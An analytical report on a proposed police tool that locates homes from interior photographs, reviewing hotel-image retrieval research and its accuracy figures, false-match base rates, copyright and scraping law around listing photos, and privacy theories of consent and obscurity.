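In 2019 Stylianou and colleagues tested a system on 17,954 pictures that travellers had taken in 5,000 hotels. For each picture, the system searched the whole Hotels-50K collection, which covers 50,000 hotels. Every test hotel was in the collection, so every search had a correct answer. No traveller had pictures in both the test set and the collection, because matching two pictures taken minutes apart by the same person on the same phone would have been too easy.

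The right hotel came first for 8.1% of the queries, which is about 4,000 times better than a random guess, right once in 50,000 tries. It was in the top 10 for 17.6% and in the top 100 for 34.8%, so an investigator who looked through all 100 results would have missed the hotel about two times in three.

Investigators often blank out the victim before searching, so the researchers also covered part of each test picture with silhouettes of people. With the largest silhouettes, up to 85% of the picture's height, the right hotel came first for 4.2% of queries and was in the top 100 for 24.0%. In the Ohio tenant's picture, the friend on the sofa also hides some of the evidence.

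The system was much better at recognising hotel chains than individual branches, and ranked the right chain first 42.5% of the time. It had evidently learned what a chain's rooms look like but not how to tell its branches apart. With homes, the equivalent mistake would be to recognise a builder's standard kitchen and return a different house with the same one.

### Training on advertisements

The same paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributed. The researchers first removed data augmentation, which rotates, crops, recolours and partly covers the training pictures so that a network learns to cope with such changes. Then they removed the travellers' pictures as well. The table gives the share of queries for which the right hotel was in the top 100.

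| Version of the system | Nothing covered | Medium silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.8% | 29.9% |
| Without augmentation | 36.0% | 12.8% |
| Without augmentation or travellers' pictures | 20.0% | 9.4% |

Augmentation barely changed accuracy on complete pictures but more than doubled it on partly covered ones. Training without the travellers' pictures cut accuracy on complete pictures from 36.0% to 20.0%. These pictures made up only about 5% of the collection, but they counted for more in training, which used equal numbers of both kinds. It is unclear whether the researchers also removed them from the collection the system searched. If they did, some of the drop came from having fewer realistic pictures to match rather than from worse training.

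Either way, a developer who has only listing photographs faces the situation in the bottom row. Hotel researchers solved this by recruiting volunteers to take pictures. *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications* (2024), by Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues, describes a redesign of the TraffickCam app that asks travellers to frame particular objects, such as a lamp or a chair. The average number of pictures per user rose from 3.7 to 10.1 after the redesign. People would probably be less willing to photograph their own living rooms for a police database. A developer could instead collect snapshots from social media or train on hotel pictures, though what the model learns from hotels may not apply to houses.

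Newer general-purpose networks, trained on enormous and varied sets of images, may have narrowed the gap. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests several of them on nearly identical dwarf statues. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on phone pictures than on camera pictures, a much smaller drop than in the hotel ablation. However, a tenant's snapshot differs from an estate agent's photograph in more than the device used.

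### Results since 2019

Scores have risen considerably since the first test, but most of the later tests were also easier. In *TraffickCam* (2019), Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless describe the search system that investigators use, which by then held more than 3 million pictures. A better training method raised the share of searches that returned the right hotel first from about 8% to about 16%, but they report the 16% figure for training data, so it may overstate performance on new pictures.

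Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues (2021), in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset*, used travellers' pictures for both the collection and the queries, which removes the mismatch between the two. Their best network ranked the right hotel first, out of 7,770, for 49.3% of 12,400 queries. They trained it to sort pictures into a fixed list of hotels, an approach they say would not be feasible with hundreds of thousands of hotels. They also say a practical system must accept new hotels without retraining. Networks trained to compare pictures can do that, but the best of them ranked the right hotel first for only 36.0% of queries.

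Bhavanasi and Stylianou also improved accuracy by training a separate model for each type of object and combining the models' answers. According to Aftab and colleagues, this method was right almost 80% of the time on the 2022 edition of Hotel-ID, compared with 60% for a model that used the whole picture. In the 2024 paper on the app, a simpler version, in which each object counts as a vote for a hotel, raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 58.3%.

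| Test | Places to choose from | Right place first | Right place in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylianou and colleagues, 2019 | 50,000 hotels | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues, comparing pictures | 7,770 hotels | 36.0% | 59.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues, sorting into a fixed list | 7,770 hotels | 49.3% | 84.8% |
| Bhavanasi and Stylianou, object by object | 3,110 hotels | Nearly 80% | – |
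| Yao and colleagues, best version | 105 rooms | 94% | – |

The rows differ in method, date and type of picture, so the table does not isolate the effect of search size. Still, the highest scores come from the smallest searches, and a national collection of homes would be far larger than any of these.

*Beyond Resolution* (2026) reports searches for particular objects among about 100 million images, roughly the number that 4 million homes with 25 pictures each would produce. The score, mean average precision, reaches 100 only if every correct image ranks above every wrong one. A strong current network scored 26.5. Comparing the top 1,000 results more closely raised the best score to 42.0, and even a perfect comparison would have reached only 50.9, because many correct images never made the top 1,000. Rooms may be easier to match than these objects, which can occupy a small part of the picture,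 but closer comparison still cannot find a house that the first search left out.

High scores can also come from favourable test pictures. Aftab and colleagues mention a colour-only method that put the right hotel in the top 50 more than 95% of the time. Herrmann, who worked on the method, attributes that result in slides to an optimised selection from a cleaned set of pictures, with travel-website photographs as both references and queries. A developer who tested a home-finding tool by matching listing photographs to other listing photographs could get a similarly high score without learning how well the tool works on other kinds of pictures.

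Another weakness of the early tests was that the networks had already trained on every hotel they would be asked about. Feizi, Casanova and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID*, measuring how reliably a network scores two pictures of one hotel as more similar than two pictures of different hotels. Every network they tried did worse on hotels it had not trained on, and worse still on unfamiliar chains. The network that did best on familiar hotels was not always the best on new ones. The share of correct first answers did not follow the same pattern, which they attributed to how they had divided the pictures. A tool for homes would constantly face unfamiliar buildings, because new listings appear every day.

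### Accuracy and coverage in the socket study

In December 2025, Aftab and colleagues reported 96% accuracy for electrical sockets, but such a figure can depend heavily on which cases a system leaves unanswered. Their first network flagged 3,759 possible sockets in the 44,630 photographs. A second network rejected 1,393 of these as light switches and other lookalikes, then classified the remaining 2,366 by type. They counted an answer as right if the country where the traveller took the picture uses that type.

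| Minimum confidence | Sockets answered | Right | Accuracy | Right answers per 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,366 | 1,967 | 83.1% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 1,741 | 1,595 | 91.6% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 1,516 | 1,421 | 93.7% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1,212 | 1,167 | 96.3% | 2.6 |

A vendor could truthfully call this system 96% accurate, though it helps with fewer than three photographs in a hundred. Both figures may be slightly too high, because some of the training sockets came from the same hotel collection.

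The researchers left the travel-website pictures out of the test because they were only 350 by 233 pixels, and the sockets were barely visible. A cracked hearth would be similarly hard to see in listing photographs scraped at about that size.

### What changes for homes

The best reason to expect better results for homes than for hotels is that a home has only one living room. When investigators search for a hotel, the collection often has no photograph of the room in the query, and another room in the same hotel may have different furniture in a different arrangement. Stylianou and colleagues say this rules out methods that depend on objects keeping their positions. In a house, the fireplace, windows and doors stay in place, so a system can check whether they line up in both photographs. Most houses are also more distinctive than a chain hotel.

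Published tests on homes are scarce. *Identification of the Breach of Short-term Rental Regulations* (2022) describes a system that looks for Irish holiday-rental posts showing the same home. It discards outdoor pictures, compares the indoor ones, and treats two posts as showing the same room if two pairs of photographs are more than 95% similar or one pair is identical. But it compares only posts by the same owner, so each post has few possible matches, and both pictures in each pair come from advertisements.

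Renovation is an obvious cause of error. Kamath and colleagues show a hotel before and after a renovation. The two pictures share only a wall lamp, and nearly everything else looks more like another hotel in the chain. A home's listing photographs stay accurate for years if the seller puts in a new kitchen before they are taken, but they become outdated if the buyer replaces the kitchen after moving in.

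Staging, or furnishing a home to attract buyers, could cause a different kind of mistake. A staging company may use the same sofa, rug and paintings in dozens of houses, and a network that relies on furniture would rate those houses as similar.

Flats in one building may have identical kitchens, bathrooms and windows. Hotels are an extreme case. Stylianou told the Global Sisters Report that every Motel 6 in the country had been renovated to look exactly the same, so a scratch on a lamp can be important. The statue test suggests that current networks can tell very similar objects apart. The best network had the right statue in its top ten for 92.8% of pictures by photographers it had not seen before, but in a search of homes, ten candidates may be ten different households.

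Sometimes photographs are listed under the wrong address. Feizi and colleagues found identical photographs listed under different hotels, and removing the duplicates cut the number of hotels from 50,000 to 45,438. A landlord could easily use one set of photographs to advertise every flat with the same layout. The tool could then find a perfect match and send the police to the wrong flat.

The hotel scores don't measure how well matching works for homes that were never listed online, because those tests used only queries whose hotel was in the collection.

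### A false-match rate of one in a million

Searching a very large collection creates a problem even for an accurate tool. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it and are not estimates of Raven's performance.

Suppose the collection covers 10 million homes, and the tool returns every home that scores above some minimum. The false-match rate is the chance that a particular wrong home scores above it. Let this be one in a million, which sounds excellent. The expected number of wrong homes per search is then:

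10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Suppose also that the true home is in the collection half the time, and that the tool finds it in 80% of those cases. The expected number of right homes per search is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The share of candidates that are right is therefore:

0.4 / (10 + 0.4) ≈ 4%

A hundred searches would return about 1,000 wrong homes and 40 right ones, and in 60 of those searches every home on the list would be wrong.

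The share of candidates that are right depends heavily on the false-match rate. If that rate is one in 10 million, about 29% would be right, but if it is one in 100,000, only 0.4% would be. These rates are per home, so a tool that compares 25 pictures of each home would need a much lower rate per picture to achieve them.

The 4% is also an average over all the candidates. The true home would probably tend to score higher than the lookalikes, so the first result should be right more than 4% of the time. Under these assumptions, it could be right in at most 40% of searches.

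### What corroboration adds

Most investigations start with some idea of where to look. If the police know that the home is in a county containing 100,000 of the 10 million homes, and lookalikes are spread evenly across the country, the county has 0.1 lookalikes on average. The share of candidates that are right then rises from 4% to 80%. *TraffickCam* already lets investigators limit a search by area.

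But lookalikes are probably not spread evenly, because builders put up similar houses close together. A second photograph of a different room has the same strengths and weaknesses. The table compares these cases. Its last row assumes a 1% chance that a wrong home also matches the second photograph, and an 80% chance that the right home does.

| Evidence | Wrong homes per search | Right homes per search | Share right |
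|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, no other information | 10 | 0.4 | 4% |
| County known, lookalikes spread evenly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| County known, two lookalikes in it | 2 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Second photograph, different room | 0.1 | 0.32 | 76% |

If the wrong house was built from the same builder's plan as the right one, its living room and kitchen would probably both match, so a second photograph would add very little. Evidence from outside the photographs, such as a lease in the right name or a car registered at the address, is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the rooms look like.

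An example in *Neos* (2026), which presents an AI agent that searches the web and examines pictures, shows how easy it is to overrate a clue. The agent had to name a Los Angeles hotel from two photographs of its interior. A reverse image search suggested several Residence Inns, and the agent compared the shelves, cabinets, dishwasher and wall pattern with pictures of the one in Marina del Rey. It then enlarged the television screen in the original and found the word "BONVOY", the name of Marriott's loyalty programme. This was evidence that the hotel was a Marriott, but Residence Inn is a Marriott brand, so only the kitchen comparison could help the agent choose between Residence Inns. The reference answer was just "Residence Inn", so the test did not check whether the agent had found the right building.

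A person checking the system's matches can reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless warn that investigators are likely to miss the correct hotel if the system shows them views in which the matching features are not obvious. They also show two similar-looking rooms from different hotels. A colour overlay meant to explain the match pairs the headboards correctly, but it also pairs the pillows in one room with the carpet in the other. An officer who wants an address might accept this wrong match because the headboards look alike.

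The investigator can then add, remove and reorder results in a report to present them "in a way that best supports the conclusions". Leaving out obvious mistakes is reasonable, but it is a problem if the report shows a colleague or a judge one good match and omits nine other homes that scored about as well.

Kamath and colleagues say they have made the hotel search available only to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works only on cases involving minors, and that they monitor it for unusual use. Analysts there presumably get much more practice at comparing rooms than a patrol officer who runs two searches a year.

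### Tests that would settle Raven's accuracy

A convincing test would use photographs taken by occupants at known addresses, in homes the developer had not used for training. It would include homes redecorated since the listing, flats in the same building, and pictures in which people block part of the room. Some of the homes should be missing from the collection, because testers could not otherwise measure how often the tool returns a confident match when no correct one exists.

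*OpenHotels*, a newer hotel benchmark, is only a partial model because every query has a right answer in its collection. But 25,045 of the collection's 41,027 hotels are decoys that never appear in the queries. The benchmark also separates 62,706 views of rooms from 54,842 close-ups of objects, so a bad score on one is visible even when the score on the other is good.

Measuring the false-match rate requires many comparisons, but the number is practical. Comparing 1,000 query photographs with 10,000 homes would give 10 million comparisons, which would produce about ten false matches if the rate were one in a million. The homes would need to include neighbours from the same developments, because a random national sample would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The developer would also have to run the test at the minimum score police use and publish the share of true homes found at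 that score.

A second test would give the results to officers and count how often they picked the right home, picked a wrong one or correctly rejected them all. After that, police departments would need to record every search and what officers found at each address. The records would have to include unsuccessful searches, because a log of only the successful ones would make almost any tool look accurate.

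## Whether the photographs may be copied

It is unclear whether Raven's developer bought a licence for the listing photographs, had people save them by hand, or scraped them. The method matters because US law has separate rules on contracts, access to computers and copyright. For example, scraping a public page without logging in probably isn't a computer crime, but it still involves copying photographs that belong to someone else.

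### Who owns a listing photograph

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs first to the person who took it, or to that person's employer if taking it was part of the job. Owning the house in the picture does not confer copyright. The National Association of Realtors calls ownership of listing photographs "fractured", because homeowners, agents, brokerage and MLS staff, and professional photographers all take them, and their contracts vary.

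A transfer of ownership has to be in writing. Brian Balduf, chief executive of the photography company VHT Studios, told the National Association of Realtors that agents with nothing in writing from their photographer should assume they have no rights. His company sells such rights, but the advice is sensible.

The National Association of Realtors describes one arrangement in which a freelance photographer assigns the copyright to the broker and keeps no rights. The broker then licenses the pictures to the MLS, which may sublicense them to vendors and other brokers. Other photographers keep their copyright and license each picture for limited purposes. Alexander Stross, a photographer in Austin, licensed pictures to an MLS there and later sued Redfin over them. A lower court ruled for Redfin without a trial, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling and sent the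 case back.

The photographer who took the 25 pictures of the Ohio house in 2018 probably still owns them or has assigned them to the agent's broker. If the seller had taken them on a phone, the seller would still own them after moving out. The buyer doesn't own them in any of these cases.

### What a licence would have to cover

A licence would settle the matter only if the licensor held the rights it granted. The terms under which Zillow and Airbnb receive photographs therefore limit what either could license to a developer.

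Under Airbnb's *Terms of Service* (2026), in the version for the United States and most other countries, hosts give Airbnb a perpetual licence that it can transfer or sublicense. Airbnb may use the pictures in almost any way, but only to provide or promote its platform. Airbnb could argue that helping the police makes the platform safer, but that argument seems weak for a tool that identifies homes from pictures from elsewhere. Airbnb says it also gives approved companies direct access to some listing content through a data connection, under separate terms.

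Zillow's rights depend on how it received a picture. Zillow's (2025) terms for agents who subscribe to Zillow Pro, a marketing service, limit use to websites and other properties run by Zillow, its authorised partners or Facebook. Zillow's *Showcase Concierge* (2025), an addendum for brokerages in a premium listing programme, is much broader and covers any of Zillow's products, services and businesses. If Zillow sold photographs for geolocation, it could argue that this was one of its businesses. There is no evidence that it has sold them for this purpose.

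| Terms | Who grants the licence | Can it be sublicensed? | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's general terms | Hosts and other users | Yes | Providing or promoting Airbnb |
| Zillow Pro | Subscribing agents | Yes | On or in connection with Zillow's, its partners' and Facebook's sites |
| Showcase Concierge | Participating brokerages | Yes | Any Zillow product, service or business |

Under Zillow's general terms, users also grant it an irrevocable and perpetual licence, according to *Broad License Grant Over User Materials*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The record matches the July 2026 version of the terms, which had changed again by October. It leaves out the end of the clause, so it is unclear whether the clause limits what Zillow can use the pictures for.

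Even the broadest of these licences may not cover a photograph if the agent who supplied it had no right to license it. VHT's contracts generally let an agent use its pictures only to sell or market the house they show. An agent with such a contract has no right to pass the pictures on for police searches, whatever the agent has promised Zillow. A developer buying millions of photographs could hardly check every photographer's contract, and would probably rely on the seller's promise that it had the necessary rights. That promise may let the developer recover its losses if a photographer sues, but it does not bind the photographer.

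### What the sites' terms forbid

Airbnb forbids the use of bots, crawlers, scrapers or other automated means to collect data or content from its platform. Saving the photographs by hand would also break its terms, because without permission people may use content only as needed to act as a guest or host, and an employee collecting photographs for Raven would be neither.

In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Automated Data Collection and Scraping* recorded a similar ban on automated access in Zillow's terms. This is weaker evidence than Airbnb's own page, because ConductAtlas later withdrew some of the Zillow clauses it had published. Even so, Zillow probably has such a ban.

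These terms are contracts, so they bind only people who have agreed to them. Creating an account usually counts as agreement. Airbnb goes further, saying the agreement takes effect when someone accesses the platform, for example by creating an account. US courts generally want evidence that a visitor had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them, so a company that never logged in could argue that it never agreed to them.

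In January 2024, in *Meta v. Bright Data*, a federal judge in California ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not stop Bright Data, a data-collection company, from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling depended on Meta's wording, and Airbnb would say that its own terms clearly cover anyone who visits. In May 2024 another judge in the same court dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of posts to which its users held the copyright. Zillow and Airbnb might face the same objection, since they usually hold only licences to the pictures on their sites.

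In 2017 Zillow told Kate Wagner, author of the blog McMansion Hell, to remove listing photographs that she had annotated to mock the design of large suburban houses. A Zillow spokeswoman told Inman (2017), a property news site, that using photographs taken from Zillow broke its terms of service. The digital-rights group EFF replied for Wagner that Zillow did not own the copyright in the pictures, and that using them for criticism was in any case fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. EFF also argued that Wagner was not bound by Zillow's terms, according to GeekWire. Zillow dropped the complaint, so no court ruled on these arguments. A company selling searches to the police would be a less sympathetic defendant than Wagner, who was a graduate student, but it would face the same question of whether it had agreed to the terms.

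If a developer broke a site's terms, the claim would belong to the site. The buyer in Ohio could not normally sue, because the contract is between the site and the developer. A police officer who only searched the finished tool would not have broken the terms, because the officer never visited the site.

### Scraping and the anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Website operators have argued that scraping their sites against their wishes breaks this law. That would be much more serious than a breach of contract because the CFAA carries criminal penalties.

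The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see.

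The best-known US case on scraping is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It reasoned that the idea of access "without authorization" probably does not apply to a page anyone can view, because access to the page isn't restricted.

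This ruling for hiQ on the hacking question is not general permission to scrape, though scrapers sometimes treat it that way. The court was deciding only whether hiQ could keep its access while the case continued, and it noted that websites might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or interference with their computers. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who created fake accounts. The next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

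Whether copying listing photographs breaks the CFAA probably depends on whether a login is needed to see them. Anyone can look at the pictures on a public Zillow or Airbnb page, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a developer who copied them would probably not break the law. Using fake accounts and bookings to get the street addresses that Airbnb withholds from the public would be much riskier.

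Even then, a company suing under the CFAA generally has to show at least $5,000 of certain kinds of loss. In January 2025 a federal judge in Delaware set aside a jury's verdict for the airline Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved that much. The case was about access to a part of Ryanair's website that required a login, and the ruling did not change the distinction between public and private pages. But it suggests that websites may find the CFAA hard to use against a careful scraper, which leaves copyright as the more serious obstacle.

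### Hosting and searching in *VHT v. Zillow*

In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group* (McKeown, 2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled on when Zillow may use other people's photographs of rooms. VHT, then the largest property photography studio in the country, sued Zillow in 2015 over its main site, where pictures stayed up after houses had sold, and over Digs, a home-improvement section where users could search for rooms by features such as marble countertops. McKeown's opinion for the court treated the photographs in groups.

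| Photographs | Number | What happened to them | Direct infringement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site | 54,257 | Stayed up after the sale | No |
| Digs, never displayed | 22,109 | Stored, and in some cases searchable | No |
| Digs, displayed but not searchable | 2,093 | Users saved them to boards | No |
| Digs, displayed and searchable | 3,921 | Zillow's staff selected and tagged them | Yes, and not fair use |

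Zillow won on the claims about its main site because it had not chosen the pictures. Agents, brokers and MLSs uploaded them and promised that they had the necessary rights. They also marked whether Zillow could keep each picture indefinitely or had to remove it when the listing ended, and Zillow's software followed those instructions. Direct infringement requires conduct that causes the copying, such as selecting the material, and running an automated system is not enough by itself.

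That defence would do little to help a developer who scraped the pictures, because the developer would have chosen the websites, written the program and started the copying, and no agent would have uploaded the pictures or vouched for the rights to them. A developer who received pictures through licensed feeds would be closer to Zillow's position.

Zillow's staff had picked 3,921 photographs on Digs and tagged them to make them searchable. Zillow did not contest on appeal that this was direct infringement, but argued that a search engine was fair use. Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor often depends on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character.

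Earlier cases had favoured search engines. The Ninth Circuit had allowed image searches to show small copies of photographs because these pointed users to the websites where the originals appeared. The Second Circuit had allowed Google to scan millions of whole books so that people could search the text and see short extracts. In VHT's case against Zillow, the court found Digs much less transformative. Digs showed full-size pictures for essentially their original purpose, presenting attractive rooms, and its results led to other Zillow pages or to shops selling similar items, not to VHT. Copyright owners also could not opt out. The other fair use factors did not change the outcome, partly because VHT was already exploring the market for licensing pictures to sites like Digs.

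### Is a police search index more like Google or Digs?

A developer defending a tool like Raven would first argue that it uses the photographs for a different purpose. The photographer took them to make a house look appealing, and an officer uses them to find an address. This is close to the use that the Ninth Circuit approved for image searches, where a picture serves as a pointer to information. Copyright also does not protect the facts that identify a house, such as the position of a window.

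A 2009 case about the plagiarism checker Turnitin may be an even better precedent for the developer. Turnitin stored students' essays and compared new ones with them. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court covering Virginia and nearby states, held that this was fair use even though Turnitin was a business and kept complete copies, because it used the essays for comparison and not for what they expressed. A reference collection uses photographs in much the same way.

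The developer could also argue that it takes no sales from photographers, because an agent who needs pictures of a house will not get them from a police database. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court gave weight to whether a commercial use serves much the same purpose as the original. The ruling made it harder for many artists to claim fair use, but it may help Raven's developer because the tool's purpose is so different.

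A photographer would answer that the developer is selling access to other people's complete pictures. Like Digs, the index would be a closed collection assembled by its owner, and it might not send anyone to the photographer's website. The Ninth Circuit also gave weight to the public benefit of search engines, which help everyone find information. A tool available only to the police adds nothing to public knowledge, though it might help solve serious crimes.

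The effect on the market can weigh against the developer even when few pictures have been licensed for similar uses. VHT had licensed only a handful of pictures for secondary uses, and none for a searchable database, yet the court counted the potential market because VHT was actively pursuing it. If photographers or MLSs start licensing pictures to companies that train or run AI systems, a developer who copies the pictures for free deprives those licensors of a fee. A developer who had paid for some of its pictures would find it awkward to argue that no such market exists.

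How the tool shows its results could decide a close case. If it stored only embeddings, addresses and a small thumbnail of each picture, it would look much more like an image search engine than Digs did. But an officer needs enough detail to notice that a chimney is on the wrong wall or that a crack in the hearth matches, so the version that is easiest to defend under copyright law may also send officers to the wrong house more often. The developer could reply that its purpose requires full-size pictures, and the Ninth Circuit has accepted a similar argument for copying whole images so that users could recognise them.

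The developer's case for fair use looks considerably better than Zillow's was, because finding an address is a different purpose from browsing pictures of kitchens. It is still far from certain to succeed, and no ruling discussed here concerns a police index of homes.

Recent AI cases do not settle the question either. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. A reference collection is also a permanent library, although listing photographs are on public display and are not pirated in the same sense. In April 2026 another California judge let the picture agency Getty Images continue most of its suit against Stability AI, which it accuses of copying more than 12 million photographs to train an image generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI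 Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The judge decided only that Getty's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. Raven's use also differs because a search for addresses does not compete with the photographs, as an image generator may.

### What infringement could cost

The Copyright Act lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of actual losses and ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. For a million photographs, the minimum would be $750 million if each counted as a separate work, but the ordinary maximum would be $30,000 if they all counted as one compilation.

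In 2019 the Ninth Circuit left open whether VHT's pictures should be counted separately and sent the question back to the trial court, which counted them separately. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the trial court's decision in full in June 2023, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al*.

Most of a developer's risk would come from a small part of its collection. Owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered their copyright before the infringement began, or soon after publication. Companies like VHT register photographs by the thousand, but an agent who takes a few pictures on a phone probably doesn't register them. Most owners would also have no way of knowing that their pictures were in a private police database.

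### *CoStar v. Zillow*

A larger case about property photographs is under way in federal court in Seattle. CoStar sued Zillow in July 2025 over more than 46,000 photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Group Sues Zillow for Alleged Copyright Infringement* (2025). CoStar said that Zillow had displayed them more than 250,000 times on its own site and that they had spread to Redfin and Realtor.com through Zillow's partnerships. It said Zillow could owe more than $1 billion.

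In March 2026 CoStar amended its complaint, which now covers more than 53,000 photographs, according to Law360's *CoStar Group Inc et al v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. At the ordinary statutory rates, damages for that many separate works would be between about $40 million and $1.6 billion. Zillow began taking down some of the photographs in September 2025, but CoStar says Zillow has since republished many of them, according to Real Estate News (2026).

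In May 2026, Zillow asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that its automated handling of pictures uploaded by users is not infringement (Adlin, 2026, *Zillow Aims To Tear Down CoStar's Property Photo Rights Suit*). A similar argument succeeded for Zillow's main site in *VHT*. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled on the request.

CoStar Group also alleges that Zillow uses the photographs as an input for its recommendations and home value estimates, for example by detecting granite countertops. This allegation is closer than CoStar's others to what a geolocation tool does. If the case gets that far, the court may have to decide whether extracting information from a property photograph is fair use when nobody needs to see the picture. A ruling for Zillow on this point would help a developer who stores only embeddings. But the court could instead decide the whole case on who uploaded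 the pictures.

CoStar has brought similar claims against CREXi, a commercial property rival that it accuses of taking more than 50,000 photographs. Some fall under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright information such as watermarks. The judge dismissed those claims but let CoStar revise them after it presented new evidence about instructions from CREXi's managers, and the revised claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to Latham & Watkins' *Real Estate Co Must Face CoStar Revived Copyright Claims*. CREXi denies wrongdoing. A developer who cropped watermarks out of listing photographs, perhaps to stop a network from treating a logo as a feature of the room, might face a similar claim.

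### What this leaves for the people in the house

None of these lawsuits is about the people who live in the rooms. If CoStar wins, Zillow will pay CoStar.

The buyer in Ohio doesn't own the copyright in the 25 pictures and has no contract with the developer. Only the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, can make a formal copyright request to take down a picture, so the buyer would need the photographer's help. In principle, the buyer could offer to buy the copyright from the photographer, which might not cost much six years after the home sale. The buyer could then sue over new copies, but licences already granted would remain valid, and the developer could still argue fair use.

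The tenant took the picture of the friend on the sofa and so owns its copyright, but the police would have a good fair-use argument for copying one photograph to run a search. The tenant has no rights in the 2018 listing photograph that reveals the address, and the friend, whom the police are looking for, owns the copyright in neither picture.

Zillow's contracts reflect the same priorities. The terms for its Showcase listings require agents to promise that they have permission to advertise the home from everyone relevant, including the property owner (Zillow, 2025). That covers the seller at the time of the listing, but not a later buyer or tenant, who can't yet be asked. They would have to base any objection to the copying on privacy law, which concerns what a picture reveals about someone rather than who took it.

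## Whether posting a listing amounts to consent

The controversy that 404 Media raised over Raven is about consent and data collection, while The Nation focused on aggregated listings as surveillance infrastructure. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about both subjects for decades, mostly over court records, social media profiles and faces. Their arguments also apply to pictures of rooms, though not equally to the seller, the buyer and the tenant in Ohio.

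### What the seller agreed to

The seller wanted as many strangers as possible to look at the 25 pictures in 2018, but that does not mean the seller agreed to let a company keep them for years and sell searches of them to the police.

Under California's privacy law, consent must be informed, specific and limited to "a narrowly defined particular purpose", and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count, according to the text in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026). A seller who signed an agent's paperwork in 2018 could hardly have consented in this way to a police search tool that nobody had mentioned. But the definition has limited practical effect, because most state privacy laws let businesses collect ordinary personal information without asking, and give people only a right to object to its sale or sharing.

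The seller also faces the least risk, because the pictures have shown somebody else's home since the move. But if the seller kept the sofa and later posts a picture of it, a tool that relies on furniture could still match it to the 2018 listing and lead the police to the buyer's home. The buyer and the tenant face more of the consequences, and neither consented.

### What "public" means

Scrapers usually defend themselves by saying that the information was already public. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Solove and Hartzog (2025) reply that "public" has at least three meanings. It can describe how widely people know or can see something. It can be an official label, as when a government opens a set of records to everyone. Or it can mean "not private", which assumes what the scraper needs to prove.

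The Ohio listing was public in the descriptive sense in 2018, when people looking for a house were reading it. In 2026 hardly anyone has a reason to open the page. No government designated the pictures a public record, although the deed to the house probably is one.

Solove and Hartzog argue that people rely on obscurity much more than on secrecy. For example, they say, people take out the rubbish in pyjamas because they are unlikely to be seen in the short time it takes. Obscurity protects the tenant's living room in a similar way. Anyone can see the room on an old Zillow page, but they would normally need the address first, and someone who has the address doesn't need to find the house. A reference collection lets them start with a photo of the room and look for the address. Similarly, a reverse telephone directory contains the same names and numbers as a phone book, but lets a stranger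 use a number to find a name.

### The setting in which people share information

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes judging privacy by the norms of the setting in which people share information. Some norms concern what is appropriate to reveal, and others who may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who may tell other doctors a patient's symptoms, but not the patient's name, to help with a diagnosis.

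Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, summarises the theory as a two-step test. The first step is to describe a flow of information by five features and compare it with the norms of a familiar setting. The table applies this step to the Ohio house.

| Feature | The listing in 2018 | The police search in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The seller's agent | The tool's developer |
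| Recipient | People looking for a house | A police officer |
| Subject | The seller and the house | The tenant and the tenant's friend |
| Type of information | What the rooms at an address look like | Where a particular person may be |
| Norm for passing it on | Anyone may look, in order to decide whether to buy | None yet settled |

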